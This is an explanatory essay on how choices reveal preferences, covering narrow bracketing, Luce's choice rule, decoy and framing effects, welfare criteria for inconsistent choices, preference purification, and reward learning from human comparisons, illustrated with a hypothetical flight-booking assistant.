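Suppose the chance of a very bad year shrinks exponentially with the size of the loss, falling by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for each further $2,000. Losing $100 on the bet then multiplies the investor's chance of ending up below any low level of wealth she fears by *e*^(100/2000), or 1.051. Winning $110 multiplies it by *e*^(−110/2000), or 0.946. The average is 0.999, so taking the bet makes the outcome she fears slightly less likely. With much less background risk, so that the chance falls by the same factor for every $500, the two multipliers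 are 1.221 and 0.803. Their average is 1.012, so the bet makes that outcome more likely, and a cautious person has a reason to refuse.

The table gives the standard deviation of background wealth above which anyone who respects dominance must accept an even bet. The Laplace and logistic distributions have exponential tails like the one in the example. The last column uses a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and assumes that wealth cannot fall below zero.

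| Gain or loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 or $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $110 or $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 or $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |

The investor's risk over a year exceeds all three figures for Rabin's bet. If she still refuses the bet, on these assumptions she is either choosing a dominated gamble or failing to combine the bet fully with her other risks. This holds whether she maximizes expected utility, weights outcomes by rank as in Buchak's theory, or is averse to losses. In Thoma and Weisberg's model, ordinary luck made a rank-weighting chooser behave much like an expected-utility maximizer. Here it removes the investor's caution about small bets, whatever causes that caution.

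The theorem has assumptions that an observer would have to check:

- The bet must be independent of the background risk. A coin toss is, but a bet on the shares of her own employer isn't.
- The chance of large losses must not shrink faster than exponentially. In a normal distribution it does, and a sufficiently cautious person could then refuse the bet without violating dominance. That is why the last column needs a floor, such as bankruptcy, below which her wealth cannot go.
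- She must care only about the probabilities of her final wealth. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who simply hates losing bets.

For a coin toss offered to an investor with volatile savings, the first two are fairly mild. The third is harder to check, since a person who says she would feel the loss may mean it. But if she judges the toss by how losing would feel rather than by its effect on her savings, an observer can still learn little from her choice about how she wants to invest them.

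### Choosing a dominated pair

Experimenters have a more direct way to catch narrow bracketing, which is to set two decisions side by side. In the same article as the epidemic question, Tversky and Kahneman told people that they faced both of these choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain in the first and gambled in the second, and 73 per cent did both. Together, those two options give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250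 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better for each outcome at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one.

These stakes were hypothetical. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory for real money, with each dollar scaled down to a penny. There, 28 per cent of participants chose the dominated pair, compared with 60 per cent in Tversky and Kahneman's own version with small real stakes. With large hypothetical stakes, about 60 per cent chose the dominated pair in both the laboratory and a representative survey of Americans. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed all four combinations as a single choice, the figure fell to 0 per cent in the laboratory and 6 per cent in the survey. Participants evidently preferred more money to less and could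 see which combination gave it. In another problem, however, listing the combinations reduced dominated choices only from 50 to 29 per cent, which Rabin and Weizsäcker say they cannot explain.

The gamble in the second decision is the gamble in the first with $1,000 subtracted from every outcome. In the first decision, which involved gains, people took a sure $240 over a gamble worth $250 on average. In the second, which involved losses, they gambled even though the sure option had the same expected value. If they had gambled in the first decision but not the second, they would have borne the same risk and been $10 richer.

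Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this trap is general. Suppose the amount a narrow bracketer would pay to avoid some gamble changes when the same sum is added to all its outcomes. Then there is a pair of independent decisions in which she chooses a dominated combination. A narrow bracketer who maximizes expected utility is safe only if she has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that her attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money she already has. The problem also arises for someone who mostly brackets broadly and gives only a very small weight to each decision on its own. But the theorem doesn't show how often people meet such pairs, and Rabin and Weizsäcker did not try to estimate how much narrow bracketing costs people in ordinary life.

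One model estimated that people made 89 per cent of decisions with narrow brackets, with little difference between groups. The model assumed that everyone had the same attitude to risk, which is certainly false and may have affected the result.

### Classifying people by how they bracket

Choosing a dominated pair shows that someone isn't bracketing broadly, but it doesn't show that she is bracketing narrowly. Someone who avoids the dominated pair may still be a narrow bracketer who happens to like taking risks with gains. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed an experiment that could identify broad bracketers, narrow bracketers and people who were neither.

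Students in two Canadian laboratories made five decisions, some of which had two parts. In one version they spent play money on imaginary apples and oranges, and Ellis and Freeman paid them 40 cents times (√apples + √oranges)², so a balanced basket was worth more than a lopsided one. A table showed what every basket would earn. In one decision there were two shops:

| | Money to spend | Price of an apple | Price of an orange |
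|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Second shop | 24 | 2 | 2 |

A student who treats each shop separately buys 1 apple and 6 oranges in the first, and 6 of each in the second. She ends up with 7 apples and 12 oranges and earns $14.93. A student who considers the shops together buys only oranges in the first, where they are cheap, and 10 apples and 2 oranges in the second. She ends up with 10 of each and earns $16. The experimenters chose the payment formula, so they did not have to guess at the students' tastes.

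In the other two versions, the students divided tokens between two risky assets or between two anonymous people. Ellis and Freeman could not know the students' tastes, so they looked for consistency. The same part appeared in several decisions, sometimes alone and sometimes with another part. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice in that part every time. Ellis and Freeman also offered nearly the same combined possibilities in one part or in two. If a broad bracketer chooses a combination that is available in both decisions, they should choose it both times.

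Across the three versions, Ellis and Freeman found that 40 to 43 per cent of the students were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing. About half passed neither test, even though the tests allowed for small mistakes. Ellis and Freeman then classified each student by the model that fit best, penalising models that allow almost any behaviour. This put 74 per cent as narrow bracketers, 13 per cent as broad and 6 per cent as something in between. The narrow model fits many of the 74 per cent only roughly. The small intermediate group suggests that people don't generally give partial weight to their other decisions. Most seem either to consider all their decisions together or not to think of doing so.

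### Combining some decisions and not others

Outside the laboratory, people may combine some decisions and keep others apart. A woman might consider her salary and rental income together but her investments separately. Ke and Zhang (2026) model this behavior in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*. In their model, she sorts her sources of income into brackets, works out the certainty equivalent of each bracket (the sure sum she would accept in its place), and adds the certainty equivalents together.

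They prove that such a person respects dominance in all possible cases only if she chooses as if she considered all her choices together and maximized expected utility. Suppose her salary bonus and her investments each have an even chance of paying £100 or nothing, and exactly one of them always pays, so she is certain to get £100. If she brackets the two separately and values each at £45, she values the pair at £90 and would give it up for a sure £95. A risk-neutral person would value each at £50 and avoid this mistake, but her choices would be the same however she bracketed.

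The example relies on a connection between the two incomes. Ke and Zhang show that if all the sources are independent, a person can bracket them in any way and still respect dominance, provided she has the same constant absolute risk aversion in every bracket. An independent risk in one bracket then doesn't change what a gamble in another is worth to her, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. They also show that merging brackets makes dominance easier to satisfy, because combinations entirely within one bracket can't lead her to violate it.

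The result depends on how the model adds up certainty equivalents and on a demanding test of dominance that covers every possible connection between her incomes. Someone whose bonus and investments have little to do with each other may never face a case like the one above. Separate brackets can even be useful. Ellis and Freeman mention work by Galperti in which a person sets separate budgets to restrain her impatience, as someone might keep rent money in its own account to avoid spending it on a holiday.

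### What one refusal tells an observer

Suppose the traveller's airline offers her a mystery fare, equally likely to be £50 or £350, in place of the usual £250. She declines. Her software assistant then has to book ten more trips, each with the same offer and an independently drawn price. Should it decline all ten offers?

The assistant can explain her refusal in at least three ways. She may feel a pound lost as strongly as four gained and look at each fare by itself. Each mystery fare is then worth −100 to her, and she would decline all ten. Or she may feel losses just as strongly but add the fares up. Ten mystery fares save £500 on average, with a 17 per cent chance of costing more than the usual total. Together they are worth about 389 to her, so she would accept them. Or she may add everything up but have constant absolute risk aversion, with each further £100 worth half as much to her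 as the one before. She would then decline one fare and, by Samuelson's argument, would also decline ten.

| | One fare | Ten fares, offered separately | Ten fares, offered as one total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to losses, brackets narrowly | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
| Averse to losses, brackets broadly | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, brackets broadly | Declines | Declines | Declines |

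All three explanations fit the one choice the assistant has seen. Her feelings about losses are the same under the first two, but her responses to the ten separate offers differ. Seeing her decline all ten would rule out the second explanation, but the assistant would have to show her the total to tell the first from the third.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove that no set of choices can reveal how a person brackets if the value she puts on two things together always equals the sum of the values she puts on them separately. The traveller in the last row values independent risks this way. Her choices could never show the assistant whether she brackets broadly or narrowly, but this wouldn't matter, because she would choose the same fares either way. Some choices would reveal how anyone else brackets, but only if the assistant offers the same overall possibilities in more than one arrangement. A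 record of purchases made one at a time may never contain such a comparison.

If she declines the fares separately but accepts them as a total, the assistant has to decide which answer to follow. Almost all of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants abandoned the dominated pair once they saw the combinations, which is a good reason to prefer the answer she gives when she sees the total. Her case is less clear than theirs because the ten mystery fares could cost her up to £1,000 more than the ordinary ones and so do not dominate them. The assistant should show her the range of totals before it books anything, because it can't infer her response to them from her refusal of a single fare.

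## When the menu or the wording changes the choice

The traveller doesn't always make the same choice from the same page. Suppose that when the site lists only the £90 and £120 flights, she takes the cheaper one three times out of four. The best-known rule for turning such frequencies into a measure of how much someone likes each option comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed it in 1959. Each option *x* has a positive value *v*(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* from a menu is

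*P*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) ÷ (the sum of the values of all the options on the menu).

The £90 flight could have a value of 3 and the £120 flight a value of 1. If the site adds a £150 flight that also has a value of 1, the probabilities become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The new flight takes bookings from the other two in proportion to their shares, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1. Luce assumed that the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. If he was right, an observer can learn the odds between two options from one menu and predict them for every other menu that includes both.

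The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example that people now usually tell about buses. In the version in *Debreu’s choice model*, a commuter can take a car or a blue bus, and suppose she takes each on half of her trips. The city then adds a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
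| After, by Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, if colour doesn't matter to her | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After the city painted a bus, she would presumably drive as often as before and split her bus trips between the two colours, whereas Luce's rule predicts that she would drive less. Splitting her bus trips changes the odds of car to blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1. An observer who had seen only her choices from the three-option menu would conclude that she likes the car twice as much as the blue bus, and would expect her to drive on two trips out of three when the red bus was off the road, but she would drive on only one out of two. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), who use a train instead of a car in their example, report that experiments have found systematic violations of Luce's rule.

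The obvious fix is to treat the buses as one option and then divide its share between the colours. To do this, an observer has to know which options the person regards as the same. For example, airlines often sell seats on one plane under two flight numbers. A traveller may see no difference between them, but someone who collects one airline's points does.

### Why a ranking can change with the menu

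The commuter likes each way of travelling as much as she did before. Other menus reverse a person's choice between two options, and what an observer should conclude depends on why the choice reversed.

Sometimes the menu carries information or has a social meaning. The economist Amartya Sen gave two examples in 1993. In one, a dinner guest who would like an apple takes nothing when only one is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude, but he would have taken one if there had been two. In the other, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, yet neither is confused. The first guest wants an apple and wants to be polite, and he can do both only when there is more than one apple. The second learns something about her host from the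 offer of cocaine.

An observer can restore consistency by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "taking the last apple" differs from "taking one of two apples". But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if the observer included every feature of a situation in its outcomes, no two situations would share an outcome, and no choice would be a guide to any other.

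A menu can also change how people compare the options without telling them anything useful. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that 36 per cent of 106 people chose an elegant Cross pen over $6. When another 115 people were also offered a second, plainly less attractive pen, only 2 per cent took it, but 46 per cent took the Cross pen. Psychologists call the second pen a decoy because it makes the better pen look more attractive. The rise in the Cross pen's share conflicts with Luce's rule, under which a new option can only reduce the shares of the others. The experiment is weak evidence by itself, because with groups of this size chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in eight.

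Many other experiments have found decoy effects, but mostly with products that the experimenters described in numbers. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that the effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. In the same year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 clearly succeeded. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first described decoys in 1982, replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference between the other options. That is a fair defence of the original experiments, but it implies that decoys may matter little in an ordinary shop. They might still matter in places such as a booking page, which presents each flight as a row of numbers.

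Seeing two options side by side can change which one people value more. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller or $20 for the larger. Without a comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

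The joint comparison seems the better guide here, because the owner will want to look things up, but it isn't always better. Two televisions in a shop may differ in a way the buyer can see only when they are side by side, and at home she will watch only one. An observer therefore needs to know whether the difference will still matter to her at home.

People may also notice only some of the options. A large American firm changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before then new employees had to sign up, and afterwards the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, report that 49.1 per cent took part under the old policy and 85.9 per cent under the new one. They suggest that some employees are passive and consider only the default. Employees might instead have taken the default as advice from the firm. But those whom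 the firm hadn't enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate, as one would expect if they had read it as a recommendation. (An observer may also be wrong about which options a person had at all, which is a separate mistake.)

These causes differ in what would change the person's mind. The dinner guest would take the apple if his host mentioned that there were more in the kitchen. The passive employee might leave the plan if someone put the form in front of her. The buyer of the smaller dictionary may change what she will pay if she is told that another one has twice as many entries. An observer who has seen only the choices can't tell which of these approaches to try.

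### Describing an event in more detail

The way events are listed can affect people in a similar way. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, compare two health insurance contracts. Under the first, the patient pays the first $500 of the cost of any surgery. The second lists laminotomies, a kind of back operation, separately from all other surgery, but on the same terms. The cover is identical, but a customer who had not thought of back operations might pay more for the second because surgery now seems more likely.

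In their model, a person gives each event *E* a weight *ν*(*E*). When she reads a list of events that covers all the possibilities, she acts as if the probability of each were its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the list. She then maximizes expected utility as usual. An event's weight needn't equal the sum of its parts' weights, and may be less.

Suppose "surgery" has a weight of 2 and "no surgery" a weight of 8. The customer then puts the probability of surgery at 2/10, or 20 per cent. If the list instead splits surgery into laminotomies, with a weight of 1, and other surgery, with a weight of 2, the probability of any surgery becomes 3/11, or about 27 per cent. If she values every dollar equally, the most she would pay for a policy worth $1,000 if she has surgery rises from $200 to $273.

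More detail can also make an event seem less likely. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2016) imagines someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely until he considers who would start it and finds an attack by either side implausible. If "war" has a weight of 3 and "peace" a weight of 7, he gives war a probability of 30 per cent. If he replaces "war" with the two possible attacks, each with a weight of 1, and "peace" stays at 7, the probability of war falls to 2/9, or 22 per cent.

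The formula is Luce's rule with events in place of options. It shares that rule's strength, since the odds between two events on the list don't depend on how finely the list divides the others. It also shares the weakness that splitting an event can inflate its probability, much as the second bus inflated the share of bus trips. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert made an error of this kind about two tosses of a coin. He listed three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. He treated them as equally likely, so he put the chance of at least one head at 2/3. Splitting the first case by the result of the second toss would have given him four equally likely cases and the right answer, 3/4.

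Ahn and Ergin built the model to account for a long series of experiments. In a 1978 study, car mechanics judged how likely it was that a particular part had stopped a car from starting, and their answers depended on whether the experimenters had listed the part's components. The mechanics must have known about the components, so the list probably reminded them of something they had overlooked. Familiarity seems to reduce the effect. When business students at Duke University estimated the salaries of Harvard law graduates, their answers depended heavily on how finely the experimenters had divided the salary range, but this made much less difference when they estimated salaries for their own school's graduates. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. People judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week differently when the experimenters led them to think of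 the other six days separately, even though nobody had forgotten those days.

An observer who uses only one list won't notice any of this, because while the list stays the same, the customer in Ahn and Ergin's model behaves exactly like someone with fixed probabilities who maximizes expected utility. The observer needs a second list to discover that her probabilities depend on the wording. He must show her the coarser list first, or show the lists to different people, because once she has read the word "laminotomy" he can't find out what she would have done without it. Even then he learns only that the two probabilities differ. To find out which is nearer the truth, he would have to look up how often people have surgery.

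### Keeping only what the choices agree on

When a person's choices differ between frames, there may be no separate record of what the person wants. Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that relies on choices alone. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but have no bearing on how good the options are. Examples are the order of a list and which option someone gets by doing nothing. By their criterion, *x* is better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions and whatever else is on the menu.

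Suppose the booking site has three layouts, each with a different feature in large type. On each layout the traveller ranks four flights as follows and takes the highest-ranked one on offer:

| In large type | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | £90 evening | £120 afternoon | £150 morning | £60 with layover |
| Landing times | £150 morning | £120 afternoon | £90 evening | £60 with layover |
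| Luggage and legroom | £120 afternoon | £150 morning | £90 evening | £60 with layover |

She never books the layover when another flight is available, so the criterion ranks the other three flights above it. It leaves the other three of the six possible pairs unranked. She takes the afternoon flight over the evening flight on two of the three layouts, but a majority isn't enough to rank one above the other. Her assistant would learn only not to book the layover.

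Each further frame can remove rankings but never add any. If a countdown clock on a special offer once got her to book the layover when all four flights were on the page, none of the six pairs would be ranked. Bernheim and Rangel would allow the assistant to disregard a situation that confused or manipulated her, but they want an explicit reason, and the choices often don't provide one. For example, they discuss a person who makes one choice in advance and the opposite choice when the moment comes. The early choice may be wiser because the person isn't yet tempted, or the later one may be wiser because the person can appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near.

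Some gaps come from menus instead of layouts. Suppose someone chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* when she sees them in pairs, but chooses *a* when she sees all three. Then *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, but *a* and *c* are unranked, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. Or a shopper might buy strawberry jam when there is one other flavour and buy nothing when there are thirty. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the jam may be best for him, since he buys it whenever the decision is simple, but they also accept that buying nothing may be best.

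Although it leaves these gaps, the criterion never overrules a choice. If a person picks something in a situation that counts, the criterion ranks nothing else on that menu as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs, so an assistant that relies only on choices and always respects them cannot learn more by using a different method. They also prove that their criterion never ranks options in a circle, each better than the next, provided the person has made choices from every finite menu.

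An observer who knows why people chose as they did can sometimes learn more about their preferences than the choices alone reveal. To test whether a feature belongs to an option or to the act of choosing it, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would survive if someone else made the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the car. Sen's guest would be rude to take the last apple himself, but not to receive it from the host, so being the last apple belongs to the act of choosing. The criterion therefore leaves "an apple" and "nothing" unranked, because the guest has chosen each over the other, even though a host who understands the guest's manners knows that he would like the apple.

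Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can also rank two options in the wrong order if the person didn't notice one of them, as when a shopper never looks past the first page of search results. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes that Masatlioglu and colleagues' model of attention can give different guidance from this criterion.

### When each person sees only one frame

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is hard to apply to most real data, because observers seldom see one person choose in several frames. Goldin and Reck work out what they can still learn about a group. They consider a choice between two options under two frames, with each person seeing only one, and make four assumptions:

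- The frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers.
- The frame a person sees is unrelated to what she would choose in either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

So anyone who chooses against the frame would have made the same choice in the other frame. At the firm with the pension plan, 49.1 per cent of employees joined when they had to sign up, and they would also have stayed in if the firm had enrolled them. Under automatic enrolment, 14.1 per cent left, and employees like them wouldn't have signed up under the old policy. Together these groups make up the 63.2 per cent whom the default didn't influence, and 49.1 ÷ 63.2, or 77.7 per cent, of them prefer to be in the plan. In general, if *s* is the share that chooses an option when the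 frame pushes against it, and *t* is the share when the frame pushes towards it, the share of uninfluenced people who prefer the option is *s* ÷ (*s* + 1 − *t*).

The assumptions don't show what the other 36.8 per cent prefer, because their choices depend on the default. If none of them prefers to be in the plan, 49.1 per cent of all employees do, and if all of them do, the total is 85.9 per cent. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck add assumptions about who follows the default. If employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences whether or not the default influences them, about 71 per cent of the influenced group and 75 per cent of all employees prefer to be in the plan. If people follow the default when they have little to gain by changing it, the figures are 56 and 69 per cent. Most employees prefer to be in the plan under either assumption, but the estimates differ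 by 15 percentage points for the influenced group, which is the group an employer would most like to know about.

Another method is to weaken the frame. Goldin and Reck give a hypothetical case in which 40 per cent of an internet company's customers share their data when they must opt in, and 65 per cent when they must opt out. The default doesn't influence the 40 per cent who opt in or the 35 per cent who opt out, and 40 of those 75, or 53 per cent, prefer to share. The company then simplifies the form, and the sharing rates become 45 and 50 per cent. Now the default doesn't influence 95 per cent of customers, 45 of whom prefer to share. Simplifying the form has removed the default's influence on another 20 per cent of customers, and only 5 of those 20, or 25 per cent, prefer to share. If the company had applied the original 53 per cent to everyone, it would have greatly overestimated how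 many people in this group prefer to share.

The method fails if some people react against the frame. Suppose 20 per cent of customers always share their data, 40 per cent follow the default, and 40 per cent distrust the company and do the opposite. The 80 per cent whose choice depends on the default might all prefer privacy. But 60 per cent share whether the default is to share or not, so the default seems to have no effect and most people seem to want to share. The method also fails if people make the same mistake in both frames. An employee may refuse to save under either default only because she gives too little thought to her old age, and Goldin and Reck would count her as preferring not to save.

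These results describe groups, but the reasoning behind them also helps in interpreting one person's choices. A choice that goes against the frame is better evidence of a preference than one that goes along with it. If the traveller had booked the £120 flight from the page with the fares in large type, her assistant could be fairly confident that she would also book it from a page with the landing times in large type. But she booked the £90 flight from the fares page, so she may only have been following the layout.

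### Whether there is a preference underneath

Goldin and Reck assume that people who follow the frame have a preference that the frame hides. Many behavioural economists also assume this, so they treat a choice that varies with the frame as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the frame's influence. Hausman called this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it depends on an implausible picture of people, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

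Infante and colleagues take the example of Joe, who eats in a cafeteria and chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. To find his real preference, we are supposed to ask what he would choose with full information and attention, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. They call this improved Joe SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and they know of no principle of reasoning that determines how. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no mistake by taking whatever is in front, just as Joe does. If being rational required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would have no grounds for saying that Joe had held it all along.

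The argument is most convincing when nothing outside the person determines the right answer. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who already had one wanted $7.12 to sell it. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but that doesn't tell us which figure is too high or too low. Someone with both valuations would take $5 over the mug when choosing between them, but would refuse to sell the mug for $5 after owning it, so Bernheim and Rangel would leave the two unranked. Infante and colleagues accept that other cases are easier. We can safely say a household is making a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity.

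Hausman replied that purified preferences need no inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for her, goes on occasional binges and regrets them straight afterwards. Her concern, knowledge and regret let us conclude that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that the example makes sense only if one assumes the inner agent. Hausman's position seems stronger, since the woman herself holds the attitudes that count against the cake. But his method works only when people have such attitudes, and students with a new mug may not have any.

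The attitudes may also depend on the moment. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for a particular time a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even for the same delivery time. If we use what someone feels after a binge to correct what she wanted before it, we are assuming that the later feeling is more trustworthy.

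A defender of purification could instead define purified preferences as the ones a person would have if all her attitudes were consistent. This definition doesn't mention an inner agent, but a person can usually become consistent in more than one way. Savage, for example, first gave the usual inconsistent answers to the Allais gambles. He then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million, decided he would not, and changed his answer to the second pair. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but point out that he simply trusted his third answer more than his first two. Someone who felt surer of the second answer could have become equally consistent by changing the first.

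*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles that economists would like to keep. One is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context in which she chooses, and the other is that her choices determine what is good for her. The principles conflict when her choices vary with the context, and the main approaches differ in which principle they use to infer what she really wants.

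Infante and colleagues would let economists replace inconsistent choices with consistent preferences, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really want. They compare this to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home. Some real people have two homes and some have none, so the economist assigns each of them one address without claiming that it is their true home. The traveller's assistant, which needs some ranking to buy tickets, could likewise adopt her ranking from the landing-times page as a working rule. But it would then be wrong to treat her next complaint as a departure from what she really wanted. As Goldin and Reck point out, this criticism wouldn't affect their figure for the employees whom the default didn't influence. Only their estimates for the other employees depend on a hidden preference. If people construct preferences when asked for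 them, as Shafer thinks, the preferences those estimates are meant to measure may not exist.

### One outcome under two descriptions

All these writers treat valuing the same thing differently under two descriptions as a defect, or at least a nuisance, but the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational. His argument is about people who know that they are looking at one outcome in two ways. He doesn't defend the answers to Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic question, where people typically fail to see that the two versions are equivalent and back down when told.

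Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He argues that a complicated decision gives a person many reasons, and that any one description leaves some of them almost invisible. In his view, a rational person should try to take account of them all, so she may have to consider the decision under several descriptions and respond to each.

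Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez has confused preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their reading, Agamemnon cares about both obedience and his daughter's life, and he faces a painful but ordinary trade-off because the sacrifice is good in one respect and terrible in the other. Another reply is that each of his preferences holds only if other things are equal, and here they aren't. One could also treat the description as part of what he chooses. He would then be comparing different objects, and there would be no inconsistency to defend.

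The first reply seems right about Agamemnon. Whatever he calls the sacrifice, he either carries it out or doesn't, and his two preferences don't settle which he should do. Bermúdez has a better case in self-control. Someone tempted to stay in bed may prefer the extra hour to the distant benefits of exercise, but prefer "having resisted the temptation" to the extra hour. She knows that exercising and resisting are the same act, and the second description helps her get up. A 1975 study supports the idea that descriptions can help in this way. Children waited an average of 13 minutes for a larger treat when encouraged to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, and 5 minutes when encouraged to think of them as yummy and chewy. But a description that helps someone wait needn't reveal a second preference. Resisting temptation may also have consequences of its own, such as pride or more confidence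 about tomorrow, in which case the second description includes something that the first left out.

When two descriptions of the same option lead a person to opposite choices, they can therefore be useful evidence of what she cares about, even if they don't settle what she wants overall. Suppose the traveller prefers the evening flight to the afternoon one when the evening flight is described as "saving £30", but prefers the afternoon flight when the evening one is described as "risking the meeting if there's fog". Her assistant has learned that she cares about the money and the meeting, but it still has to mention both and ask her which flight to book.

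## Learning what people want from their choices

So far the traveller's assistant has reasoned about her informally. Engineers usually have such systems learn a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes or behaviours that the system then tries to maximize. The most common method assumes that people tend to choose what they like best but sometimes don't. If *r*(*x*) is the reward of option *x*, the probability that someone picks it from a menu is

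*P*(*x*) = exp(*βr*(*x*)) ÷ (the sum of exp(*βr*) over all the options on the menu).

*β* measures how sensitive her choices are to reward. When *β* is zero, she picks at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best option. This is Luce's rule with exp(*βr*(*x*)) as the value of each option, so it has the same problem with red and blue buses.

A learner uses the formula in reverse. It starts with a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. When it observes a choice, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that the method applies to much more than shopping. For example, a person who shows a robot how to do a task has chosen one demonstration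 from all those she could have given. Learning rewards from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Companies that train chatbots mostly use menus of two. A person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. With two options and *β* set to 1, only the difference in reward matters:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends on the difference between their rewards. The chance is 50 per cent if the rewards are equal, 73 per cent if the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Engineers fit a reward function to a large set of people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

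### A flight that wasn't on offer

Suppose the traveller chooses a two-stop flight for $300 over her only alternative, a one-stop flight for $900. The assistant is trying to infer what she would pay to avoid a stop, and assigns equal probability to two values, $0 and $100. It measures reward in dollars and sets *β* at 0.02 per dollar, so it expects her to choose the better of two flights 73 per cent of the time if that flight is worth $50 more to her. However, its model of the menu wrongly includes a direct flight for $350, which had sold out.

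| | Stops don't matter to her | Each stop costs her $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of two stops for $300 | −300 | −500 |
| Reward of one stop for $900 | −900 | −1,000 |
| Reward of the direct flight for $350 | −350 | −350 |
| Chance of taking two stops, true menu | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Chance of taking two stops, assistant's menu | 73.1% | 4.7% |

Somebody who minded stops would nearly always have flown direct on the assistant's menu, so the assistant calculates a probability of 0.731 ÷ (0.731 + 0.047), or about 94 per cent, that she doesn't mind them. On the true menu she would have taken the two-stop flight in either case, so her choice leaves the odds almost exactly even.

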